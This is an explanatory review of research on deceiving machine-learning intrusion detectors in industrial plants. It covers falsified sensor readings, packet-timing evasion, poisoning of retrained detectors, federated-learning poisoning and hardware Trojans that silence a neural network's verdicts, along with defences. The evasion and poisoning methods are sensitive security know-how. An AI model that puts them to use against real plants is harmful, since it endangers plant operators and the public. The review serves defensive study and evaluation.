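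All of these attacks also depend on access. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which proposes an attack on the timing of network data, notes that Erba et al. and Zizzo et al. both assume an attacker who can rewrite the values that field devices report. The 2025 study of covert attacks surveyed real incidents and published vulnerabilities, and concluded that water treatment systems remain highly exposed. This makes the assumption plausible for some plants, but it is not evidence that intruders have falsified readings. Fully authenticating sensor signals would remove the opportunity to falsify them on the network, but would hamper normal operation to some extent.

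The attack needs little computation. Erba and colleagues trained the black-box attacker's neural network on a laptop in 36 seconds for BATADAL and about eight minutes for WADI. It is harder to break into the plant's network, work out which signal belongs to which instrument, and cause physical damage despite the safety equipment.

More capable AI systems could make concealment much easier if they help attackers break into industrial networks or interpret unfamiliar plant data. The experiments described here can't show how much easier, since they all begin with an attacker who is already inside. Help with writing and training a neural network would save an attacker little effort. The risk to an individual plant is probably better judged by how hard it is to reach the connection between the PLCs and the detector than by how hard it is to calculate the false readings.

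## Can detectors that read network traffic be deceived in the same way?

Traffic-based detectors also misjudge deliberately altered inputs, but an attacker has less direct control over them. An intruder on the link between a PLC and the SCADA system can replace one sensor value with another. A traffic-based detector, however, uses numbers that monitoring software computes from observed packets. An attacker can change those numbers only by sending different packets or sending them at different times.

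### From packets to features

Monitoring software usually sorts packets into flows. A flow contains all packets that share the same address pair, ports and transport protocol. For each flow, or for each short time window within it, the software computes a feature vector, which is a list of numbers such as the packet count, the total bytes, the duration, the average gap between packets and the largest packet length. The detectors in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* use five such features, while some public datasets offer 80. A detector for industrial traffic may also read fields inside a command, such as the code that specifies whether a PLC should read or write a value.

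*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) distinguishes changes to features from changes to traffic. In a feature-space attack, the attacker edits the feature vector, for example by increasing a flow's duration. In a problem-space attack, the attacker rewrites the malicious program so that it pauses between packets, and the monitoring software then computes a longer duration. An attacker would need full control of the component that computes the feature vector to edit it on a real network.

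The features of a flow also depend on each other. For n packets with an average gap of g seconds, the duration is

D = (n − 1) · g

A flow of eleven packets with an average gap of one second lasts ten seconds. FGSM changes each feature separately, so it might raise the duration to 12 seconds and lower the average gap to 0.9. But ten gaps of 0.9 seconds add up to nine seconds, so no sequence of eleven packets can have both values. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes a similar contradiction, in which a flow lasts longer although the gaps shorten in both directions.

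Other changes fail for simpler reasons. A header flag can only be 0 or 1, and many protocol numbers have no meaning. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of a negative port number, which would immediately reveal the manipulation. Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't write. Even changing a feature to a permitted value can spoil the attack, because the receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and a malicious command may do nothing once its content changes.

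Attackers can still change the timing and length features by delaying packets or padding them with extra bytes, as *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) explains. But one change to a packet usually alters several features at once, and some of those changes may make the flow look more suspicious. elShehaby and Matrawy note that padding packets blindly can make an attack easier to detect.

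### A large drop in accuracy, and what it measures

Most published attacks on traffic-based detectors ignore these constraints. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1.23 million flows from a network of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are everyday equipment with a network connection. The models classify each flow as benign or as one of 11 types of attack. Two are neural networks, and the third is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

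The researchers altered 30 features with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeated the gradient step 40 times. A random forest has no gradient, so they tested it on the examples they had made against the first network. The table shows accuracy when no feature changes by more than 0.01 or 0.1 standard deviations.

| Model | Unaltered | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.1 |
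|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on ordinary data can hide severe fragility, and they recommend convolutional networks (CNNs) for hostile environments. The conclusion is well supported within their test, but the recommendation is not, because the model they call a CNN has six fully connected layers and no convolutional ones.

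Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's collapse to the fixed thresholds in decision trees, where a tiny change can send a flow down a different branch. But their experiment does not rule out another explanation. Their 30 features include each flow's identifier and timestamp. If the creators of the dataset ran each attack in its own time slot, the forest could have learned to recognise attacks by when they occurred, and a small shift in the timestamp would then be enough to make it misclassify them.

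Accuracy is also a poor measure of how many attacks would go unnoticed. A port scan that the model mistakes for another kind of scan counts as an error, although it would still raise an alarm. The researchers altered the benign flows too, which a real attacker would have little reason to do. A model that labelled every flow benign would score about 27%, close to the forest's result, but a model that raised many alarms with the wrong labels could score the same. Raj and colleagues concede that their altered samples would be broken packets.

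### Attacking a detector without seeing it

The forest in that experiment failed on examples made against a different model, an effect called transferability. An attacker can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, on similar data, use its gradients to create examples, and then use those examples against a detector whose parameters they have never seen.

Why this works is still uncertain. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a study by Ilyas and colleagues that traces the weakness to the dataset. In their explanation, models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, whatever their architecture. The review also reports that adversarial examples transfer easily to other models when any error will do, but rarely when they must produce a specific wrong answer. This matters for a detector with 12 classes because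 an intruder needs it to answer "benign".

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) measured transfer on a larger scale, using 6.3 million flows with 20 types of attack from a collection that merges several office and IoT datasets. Alatawi altered only malicious flows, using eight methods against one neural network, and then tested that network and 14 other models. Each model classified flows as either "normal" or "attack", so every missed attack counts as an evasion. The table gives recall for some of the models.

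| Model | Recall, unaltered attacks | Recall, altered and unaltered together |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate neural network | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Single decision tree | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Second neural network | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| LightGBM, a sequence of decision trees | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The second column understates the effect because just over half of the attacks in it are unaltered. If the models still caught 87% of those, they must have caught only about 44% of the altered ones to reach an average of 0.67. They would then have missed about 56% of the altered attacks, which agrees with the average success rate of 0.56 in the body of Alatawi's paper. The abstract gives 0.41, which doesn't fit the table.

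Attack success depended heavily on the method. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary. Two of the other methods transferred poorly to most models.

These results also weaken the explanation that Raj and colleagues give for their random forest. LightGBM also relies on thresholds in decision trees, yet it was the most resistant of the 15 models. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) predicts that transfer will work best between models with similar architectures, but the second neural network lost far less recall than the random forest, despite being more similar to the surrogate. A plant owner can't tell from the type of model alone whether it will resist transferred examples.

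Alatawi also proposes AR-NIDS, which detects altered flows in two stages. An ensemble of LightGBM models first classifies each flow as normal, attack or adversarial. A second model then identifies which of the eight methods produced an adversarial flow. The first stage let only 3% of the altered attacks pass as normal. All of these came from ZOO, a method that estimates gradients from trial inputs, and 27% of ZOO's examples passed. The second stage identified the correct method 97% of the time.

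These are good results for a narrow task. Alatawi trained and tested AR-NIDS on the same eight methods, with the same surrogate and settings. Alatawi acknowledges that the second stage hasn't been tested on unfamiliar methods, and the same limit applies to the first. The altered vectors also did not have to correspond to possible traffic, so the system may partly have learned to recognise contradictions between features. That would help against impossible flows but not against a real attacker's packets.

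### How much does secrecy protect?

An outsider who prepares adversarial examples on a surrogate model needs suitable data and must know, or guess, which features the detector uses and how it scales them. elShehaby and Matrawy discuss a botnet attack that works with real traffic and needs no access to the detector, but they note that it assumes the attacker has half of the detector's training data. Attackers can hardly use trial and error, because a network detector sends its verdicts to the operators, not to them.

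Adversarial examples transfer less reliably between two models the more the models differ. *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) found that examples transferred perfectly in some cases on three datasets, but with difficulty when both the model and its training data differed.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested a milder difference by retraining three detectors every day on a mixture of old and new traffic. Attacks that used the current day's gradients badly reduced the accuracy of all three. One day later, attacks based on the old gradients left accuracy above 90%. Retraining also exposed some of the hidden attacks on SWaT. But elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment covered only three days of one dataset, and Alatawi's examples survived the much larger step from a neural network to decision trees. Secrecy and regular retraining raise the attacker's costs,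 but a defender can't count on either to stop a transferred attack.

### Success rates when the packets have to exist

Vitorino et al. (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection*, warn that unconstrained methods produce mostly harmless or impossible flows, and occasionally a realistic one by chance. Alatawi describes the 2026 evaluation as an analysis of features, not of attacks that could be sent as packets. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, likewise treat their own changes to features as evidence only of a weakness in the model.

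*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* allows a more direct comparison. Its main attack changes only when packets are sent, and the researchers recompute every feature from the new times. Under the largest permitted shifts in one dataset, a neural detector missed at most 1.4% of the time windows it had previously detected for floods, scans and password attacks, but 41% for ransomware. In the other dataset, it missed from 13% for web attacks to 96% for one type of denial-of-service attack. Some of the missed windows no longer contained any packets, so they produced no record to classify.

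The researchers also ran an attack that changed features freely and used the detector's answers to improve each attempt. Against a random forest, it succeeded substantially more often than the timing attack, though they compared the two on only one type of attack. It needed up to 328,870 trial inputs for a single type of attack. Between 44% and 67% of the windows from the unconstrained methods failed a check for arithmetic consistency.

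That range is only a rough guide. The same check also rejected many windows from the timing attack, whose features must be consistent because they come from an actual sequence of packets. The researchers attribute these rejections to edge cases in windows with few packets, so the check probably rejects some valid traffic. They also changed the packet times in recordings and didn't test whether the delayed attacks would still have caused harm.

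Attacks that follow the rules of network traffic can still be very effective. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes TANTRA, a 2022 method that gives malicious packets the timing of normal traffic. It reportedly evaded three detectors in an average of 99.99% of cases across eight types of attack. The attacker must first record normal traffic on the target network.

| Work | What changes | Computed from a packet sequence? | Reported effect |
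|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Flow features | No | Accuracy of 27% to 96% after the smallest change |
| Alatawi | Flow features | No | About 56% of altered attacks pass as normal |
| *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* | Packet timing | Yes | 0% to 96% of detected windows pass, depending on the attack |
| TANTRA | Packet timing | Yes | 99.99% of attacks pass |

No standard correction converts a feature-space success rate into a realistic one. Constraints rule out many altered vectors, so the rates in the first two rows probably overstate what those methods could achieve on a network. But a detector that depends heavily on timing may fail almost completely against an attacker who controls timing. Defenders learn more from testing with replayed packets on their own network than from a feature-space success rate.

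### From office and IoT networks to Modbus

Neither 2026 evaluation reports results for an industrial protocol. One of the two datasets in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* includes Modbus TCP, which supervisory computers use to read and write values in PLCs, but the paper does not break down its results by protocol. Jadidi and colleagues (2022) used Modbus data and an IoT dataset.

*Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (Omar, 2026) describes CIC Modbus 2023, a public dataset from a simulated electrical substation that covers nine types of attack. The dataset reproduces the constant polling of a real control system, but it lacks other protocols, irregular timing, environmental noise and labels for individual packets. An earlier LSTM detector reached 84.2% accuracy on these data without anyone trying to deceive it, far below the 99% that Raj and colleagues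 obtained on IoT traffic.

The larger office datasets have problems too. elShehaby and Matrawy found many extreme values in the one they used and agree with earlier criticism of its labels. The IoT dataset that Raj and colleagues used contains only about half a dozen flows from one of its attack types, and all three models failed to learn that type.

Industrial traffic differs in ways that could help the defender. According to earlier work that Omar cites, the most informative features for detecting Modbus attacks are the message's length, its checksum and its function code, which specifies the requested operation. An attacker has little freedom to change these. For example, if the attacker replaces the function code in a write command with one for reading, the command no longer changes anything in the plant. When a supervisory computer polls the same values every second, an extra write command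 also stands out more than an unusual connection would on an office network.

The same regularity could help an attacker who imitates normal traffic, because a fixed polling rhythm is easy to record and copy. Which of these two effects is stronger is still unknown and cannot be determined from results on office and IoT networks.

Some harmful Modbus traffic can evade detection without being disguised. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who can inject, replay or modify messages. If that attacker changes only the number inside a message, such as a tank level on its way to the SCADA system, the function code, message length and packet count stay the same. A detector that reads only those features will miss the change, although a process-based detector may still find that the false level is inconsistent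 with the plant's other readings.

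## Can an attacker corrupt the data from which the detector learns?

An attacker who controls only a sensor must deceive both the PLC and the detector with the same false value, which is hard. But if the plant retrains its detector on recent readings, the attacker can first send slightly false readings until the detector classifies the planned attack as normal. Corrupting a detector's training data like this is called poisoning.

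### Why owners retrain a detector

Pumps wear, instruments lose calibration, water gets colder in winter and factories change their recipes. A detector that learned the plant's behaviour before such a change will produce larger errors and more false alarms after it. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define this concept drift as a change in the joint probability of the readings X and their correct label Y:

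P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, Y)

Some readings may become more common, as low water temperatures do in winter. Or a reading's meaning may change, as when a flow that used to indicate a fault becomes normal after the plant installs a larger pump.

Drift can be severe. Zizzo and colleagues compared two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed and found that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until they retrained it, according to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021).

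An owner can retrain the detector on a fixed schedule or wait for signs of drift. Either way, a person or a program must decide which new readings are normal. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, 2025) explains that drift and anomalies are hard to tell apart, and that confusing them lowers accuracy and causes needless updates. A level sensor that reads slightly higher every week may be ageing, or an attacker may be adjusting it.

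### A threshold that follows the data

Suppose a detector's threshold is the 99th percentile of its last 1,000 one-second errors. Most errors are near 0.0002 and the threshold is 0.001. As in the earlier example, the detector raises an alarm only when the average error over 60 seconds exceeds the threshold.

Now an attacker falsifies one reading every 50 seconds, just enough to give that second an error of 0.002. A 60-second window contains at most two such seconds, so its average stays below 0.0003 and no alarm sounds. But the last 1,000 errors include 20 at 0.002, so the next recalculation moves the threshold to 0.002. Two more rounds, with errors of 0.004 and then 0.008, raise it to 0.008. The reading of 0.90 in the first example, with its error of 0.005, could then continue indefinitely without an alarm.

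The owner could leave every error above the current threshold out of the recalculation. This prevents the threshold from rising but lowers it a little each time, even without an attacker, because the largest normal errors are always excluded. False alarms then become more frequent.

Retraining the network can have the same effect even if the threshold is fixed. The network learns to reproduce the false readings, so its error on them eventually falls below the threshold.

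### How much poisoning it takes

Kravchik and colleagues tested whether an attacker could retrain a network in this way. Their detector was an autoencoder that reads short sequences of sensor and actuator values. At each moment it takes the largest gap on any signal instead of the average:

r = max_i |x_i − x̂_i|

A large deviation in one signal therefore counts fully, no matter how many others the detector monitors. The detector raises an alarm if r stays above the threshold throughout a short window. The usual threshold was 0.2, a fifth of a signal's normal range. After each round of poisoning, the researchers retrained the network on the new readings and the most recent part of the old data, excluding anything that had raised an alarm.

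The attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. The researchers consider this knowledge realistic because states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. An attacker who didn't know the schedule would have to repeat the poisoning over a longer period. To avoid alerting the operators, the attacker must ensure that the false readings don't raise an alarm and that the retrained detector doesn't raise alarms on normal data.

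The first experiments used artificial wave-shaped signals. Each poisoning sample covered two full cycles of the signal, and the original training set was as long as ten such samples. When the final attack stayed within the signal's normal range, the attacker could hide a deviation of 0.9, nearly the whole range. This took between 12 and 85 poisoning samples, more than the entire original training set. Attacks that went beyond the normal range were harder to hide, and the attacker could hide a deviation of at most 0.5. The detector's output layer also limited these attacks, because it cannot produce values far outside the normal range.

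They then simulated seven attacks from SWaT, in which a false tank level makes the PLC overfill or drain a tank. The detector monitored three or four related signals, and the attacker falsified only the level. The table gives the smallest number of poisoning samples that hid each attack with the better of two methods.

| False tank level | Threshold | Samples, sequences of 2 time steps | Samples, sequences of 30 time steps |
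|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, rising by 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| Stage 1, above the high mark | 0.2 | 1 | 19 |
| Stage 1, below the lowest mark | 0.2 | 1 | 9 |
| Stage 3, falling by 1 mm a second | 0.1 | 1 | Not achieved |
| Stage 3, above the highest mark | 0.2 | 1 | 11 |
| Stage 3, above the highest mark (second attack) | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Stage 4, below the low mark | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |

When the detector used short sequences, a single poisoned sample hid six of the seven attacks. Longer sequences made poisoning harder because the false readings had to fit more of the signal's recent history. The two gradual attacks were the easiest to hide at the usual threshold of 0.2, requiring only one or two poisoned samples at any sequence length. At a threshold of 0.1, the attacker could hide the falling level in stage 3 only from the detector with the shortest sequences.

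The usual threshold was also loose. The researchers could lower it to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so a carefully tuned detector would probably have resisted better than most rows suggest. They also had to recreate the attacks on normal data, because the SWaT recordings contain only the false levels, not the true ones.

An earlier version of this work, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), concluded that such detectors strongly resist poisoning. The researchers could hide only weakened versions of four out of ten SWaT attacks. Monitoring two more related signals stopped three of these, and a lower threshold stopped the fourth. Yet in the later study, two of the same attacks succeeded after one sample against a detector that monitored the same four signals. The researchers changed both the poisoning method and the way they simulated the attacks, so it is unclear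 which change mattered. Defenders should be cautious about claims of resistance based on one failed attack method.

### Poisoning a plant that reacts

In a running plant, unlike in recorded data, the PLC responds to a falsified reading by opening or closing valves, which alters other readings and may expose the poisoning. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with an attacker who controls one sensor and wants to force the plant into a safety shutdown.

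The researchers designed four attacks, and all of them succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts during each attack. After poisoning, it raised none during three of the attacks, and during the fourth it raised alerts only shortly before the shutdown, too late to help.

However, the attack was difficult to prepare. The same false readings could shut the plant down at one moment but not a little later, and the poisoning itself could cause a shutdown too early. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. For the shutdown model, they collected between 518 and 19,537 test cases per attack, which was possible because they had the simulator. An attacker without an accurate copy of the plant would have to experiment on the plant itself, with a high risk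 of discovery.

The attack's success also depended on what the attacker knew about the detector. In 70 tests on artificial signals, poisoning designed for the autoencoder never hid the attack from a convolutional network. It reduced that network's error by a similar amount, but not enough to avoid an alarm. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, false readings at run time transferred much better between these two kinds of network. A different architecture may therefore protect better against poisoning than against false readings at run time, but the poisoning tests used only one convolutional network and simple signals.

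### Attack data that enter the training set by mistake

Even a detector that is never retrained automatically has to be trained once. Engineers may include an unnoticed attack in the "normal" recordings, misalign the start and end times of a known attack, or use data from a historian that an intruder has altered. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* measures the effect of such contamination on 11 detectors trained on SWaT. The researchers added randomly chosen attack moments to the normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its original size. The table shows results for six of the detectors.

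| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a reading's surroundings are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |

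The LSTM autoencoder had the best score on clean data, but adding 1% attack data to its training set halved that score to about 0.44. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.57 at 10%. For that detector, 1% was about 2,800 one-second records, or 46 minutes of data. Adding moderate random noise to normal records had little effect on any detector.

An owner who doubts the quality of the training data thus has a reason to accept a slightly lower benchmark score from a simpler method. But the researchers did not tailor the added data to each detector, and they cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning distorted detectors based on principal component analysis. The simpler method's stability here is evidence that it tolerates careless data handling, but not that it would withstand a skilled attacker. The random sampling also allowed neighbouring seconds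 of the same attack into both training and test data, so the experiment mostly shows how badly a detector handles an attack it has already learned as normal. The researchers set every threshold on clean data with labelled attacks, which a plant with a corrupted historian might not have.

### When several sites train one detector

In federated learning, several sites train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of raw data. This lets a plant benefit from other sites' experience without revealing its own process. But nobody can directly inspect the data behind another site's update, so a single dishonest or compromised participant could corrupt the detector for everyone.

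The damage from poisoned updates depends on how the system combines them. In *BRFID* (2026), three participants each contributed 100 decision trees to a joint random forest that classified office network traffic. One participant deliberately trained its trees on wrong labels, but the joint accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points because the 200 correctly trained trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. This protection requires most of the trees to be correctly trained. Averaging the parameters of neural networks involves no such vote, so the result is weak evidence about the detectors in this field.

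*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) covers a harsher case, an IoT detector under a 50% attack rate. Without a defence, the detector's F1 score was 0.55 when the participants had similar data. With a defence that audits the updates, it reached 0.84 when their data differed. Because the data conditions differed, the gap between these scores does not measure the benefit of the defence. Removing the central server does not solve the problem. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), where vehicles learn directly from each other, the effects of false labels spread over several steps to vehicles the attacker had not touched.

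### Defences and their price

The easiest defences are changes to the detector's settings. Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering the threshold increased the number of poisoning samples required and eventually made the attack impossible, but at the risk of more false alarms. Increasing the sequence length from 1 to 40 time steps reduced the average F1 score on SWaT only from 0.846 to 0.824. They also ran two detectors in parallel on artificial signals, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. Hiding a deviation of 0.5 took 8 samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone and 62 against both together. Operators who use this approach have to maintain a second model and deal with the false alarms it adds.

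Retaining more old data also slows poisoning. In Kravchik and Shabtai's tests on artificial signals, the number of poisoned samples needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. But retaining old data slows the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes just as much.

Owners can also vet the data themselves. They might record reference data after technicians have calibrated the instruments, then store it where nobody can alter it unnoticed. Secure storage alone would not stop the attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' study, who falsifies the value before it is recorded. Owners also need an independent measurement, such as a manual reading of the tank level, to check the recorded values. They have to record and check new reference data whenever the process changes.

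Limiting how much the model can change in one update prevents sudden corruption but only delays a patient attacker. If each weekly update can shift the accepted level by 0.01 of the sensor's range, the attacker needs 20 weeks to shift it by 0.2 of the range. The owner therefore also needs to limit the total change since the last vetted reference. Both limits will sometimes block a justified update, for instance after the plant replaces a pump.

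Engineers can compare the current model with a frozen copy of an older one to see how far it has moved in total. If the new model accepts readings that the old one flags, they know which instruments to check. They can't tell from the comparison whether the cause is drift or poisoning, and the two models' results will differ more often as the plant ages. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) proposes a partial version for network traffic, which freezes selected parts of the model during an update to preserve what it learned earlier. This method is meant to handle natural drift and is not a tested defence against poisoning.

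Finally, a person can approve each retraining. *METANOIA* (2025), which concerns attacks on ordinary computers, mentions several detectors that already retrain under human guidance. In a plant the size of SWaT, a week of data contains about 31 million values, so nobody can review them one by one. But an engineer can review a short list of what changed, such as levels that only the new model accepts, and compare it with the maintenance log. A change that matches no repair, recipe or season is a good reason to postpone the update. But until the update, the outdated detector continues to produce false alarms, and an attacker who has copied its parameters has longer to use them.

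## What can a hardware Trojan do to a detector?

The attacks described so far change either the readings and packets a detector receives or the records it learns from. A hardware Trojan is instead a malicious change to the chip that does the detector's calculations. The chip can then return "safe" during an attack even when the readings are true and the trained model is intact. Researchers have demonstrated this almost entirely on image classifiers, and there appears to be no published test on an intrusion detector.

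### Why some detectors run on dedicated chips

A process-based detector for a water plant doesn't need special hardware. WADI reports new values once a second, and an autoencoder like the one in Erba and colleagues' experiments can process them on a laptop in about 5 milliseconds. Network traffic arrives much faster, and a detector inside a vehicle or a field device also has little power and space.

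Khandelwal, Walsh and Shreejith (2024), in *Quantised Neural Network Accelerators for Low-Power IDS in Automotive Networks*, built a detector for the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects a car's control units and has no built-in authentication. The detector runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. It classifies a message in 0.12 milliseconds, fast enough for over 8,300 messages a second, and uses 0.25 millijoules for each one. An 8-bit version of the network used 9.12 joules on a graphics processor, about 36,000 times as much. The detector takes up less than 4% of an FPGA that also contains the control unit's ordinary processor, so the car needs no extra computer.

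FPGAs also have predictable timing. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) recommends them for safety-critical tasks such as monitoring brakes, because the response time of small graphics processors can vary when they run several tasks at once. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) mentions FPGA detectors that process network traffic as fast as it arrives. A company that needs many identical chips can instead order an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which nobody can reconfigure after manufacture.

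But a short deadline doesn't always require a custom chip. *BGA* (2026) proposes a traffic-based detector for industrial networks with a target response time of 10 milliseconds, and reports meeting that target on ARM processors, which are common in small devices. Ordinary processors can contain Trojans too, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists graphics processors among the possible targets. However, unlike most makers of custom chips, the maker of a general-purpose chip doesn't know which of the chip's calculations will produce a detector's verdict.

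### How a Trojan gets into a chip

Few sellers of neural-network hardware make every part themselves. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) describe a supply chain of design houses, foundries, and suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks and design software, any of which could insert a Trojan. They add that a government might pressure a foundry to alter products meant for other countries.

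In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) consider a customer who sends a trained model to an outside company and gets back a chip. The company needs the complete model to do this work, so it also learns which circuit will compute which part of the model's output. The customer can hardly check the chip by reading the model back out of it, partly because an FPGA's configuration is typically encrypted. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot hardware, but they concede that such attacks have not been widely observed on neural-network chips.

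A Trojan consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a particular input, a rare value inside the network or a certain number of completed calculations. The payload is what it then does. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. If f is the model on a clean chip and f_T is the same model on the altered one, then for an ordinary input x and an input x′ that meets the trigger condition,

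f_T(x) = f(x), but f_T(x′) ≠ f(x′)

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model acquired in training, so the same model makes the same mistake on any chip. A mistake caused by a Trojan disappears when an engineer runs the model on a clean chip. If the trigger is a counter, the input may be ordinary. In the earlier example with three sensors, an attacker had to report 0.71 instead of 0.90 to bring the error below the alarm threshold. A Trojan could change the detector's verdict without altering the 0.90. Comparing the model file with the original would not reveal the Trojan, because it is in the circuit that runs the model.

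### How small can the change be?

Clements and Lao appear to have been the first to study hardware Trojans in neural networks. They chose an image as the trigger and calculated which neurons in one layer the payload would have to alter for the network to misclassify it. In a seven-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the fifth layer's 5,880 neurons, or about two, was enough.

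Clements and Lao write in their abstract that forcing a specific wrong digit required altering 0.03% of neurons. In their results, that figure is for causing any wrong digit, which is easier, and forcing a specific one took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. Neither attack changed the network's answers on the test images. Clements and Lao simulated the altered neurons in software and didn't build a circuit, so their percentages don't measure how much larger a chip would become.

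This kind of trigger fails if the user never shows the network that image. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) proposes a trigger that responds to rare values inside the network. It activated on 20 of 1,000 images. The payload then replaced the next image with one stored on the chip. The altered designs used 0.9% and 2.1% more look-up tables, the small configurable elements from which an FPGA builds its logic.

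Amgain and colleagues made the circuit smaller by moving part of the work into the model. They adjusted one to three neurons to respond unusually strongly to a small square in the corner of an image. The model still classifies such images correctly. The Trojan checks only whether the outputs of these neurons exceed a limit and, if they do, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

They tested this on MNIST and three other image datasets. With one adjusted neuron, every image with the square received the attacker's label when the Trojan was present, and at most 0.6% did without it. The three-neuron version succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. The table shows what the three-neuron version would add to three accelerators (circuits specialised for running neural networks).

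| Network on the accelerator | Power without the Trojan | Added chip area | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 186.7 mW | Below 0.01% | 0.01% |
| LeNet | 51.6 mW | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 0.7 mW | 0.10% | 3.39% |

The overhead of "as low as 0.01%" in the paper's abstract is the best case. The Trojan is the same size in all three rows, so its share depends on the size of the accelerator around it. The VGG-16 accelerator is very compact, and its percentage increase in power is over 300 times as large. Amgain and colleagues got these figures from design software and did not have a chip made.

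### Passing the checks

Amgain and colleagues tried nine defences against backdoors in models. Two search a model for signs of tampering, and neither found any in five trials. Others look for suspicious inputs and did about as well as guessing. Retraining the model left the one-neuron version of the attack fully effective. The model gives correct answers until it runs on the altered chip, so these defences had little to detect.

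In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) instead attacked the design software, FINN, which automatically turns a trained network into a configuration for an FPGA. The attacker alters FINN so that, when a customer uses it, it adds a Trojan to the last layer, where the network calculates a score for each class. The attacker needs neither the customer's model nor the training data. FINN can check the result against the original model, but it uses a single input and resets the design each time, so a Trojan triggered by a counter never activates during the check.

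The researchers ran the altered designs on a real board. In one set of tests the Trojan acted on every fifth image, and in the other on the fifth and all later images. The table gives the accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Payload | When it acts | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raises the score of one class | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
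| Raises the score of one class | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swaps the scores of two classes | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swaps the scores of two classes | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lowers the score of one class | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lowers the score of one class | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

An accuracy of about 10% means that the network gave the same answer to every image. Lowering the score of one class reduced overall accuracy far less, although this payload most resembles a silenced alarm. The network mostly stopped reporting that class but still recognised the other nine.

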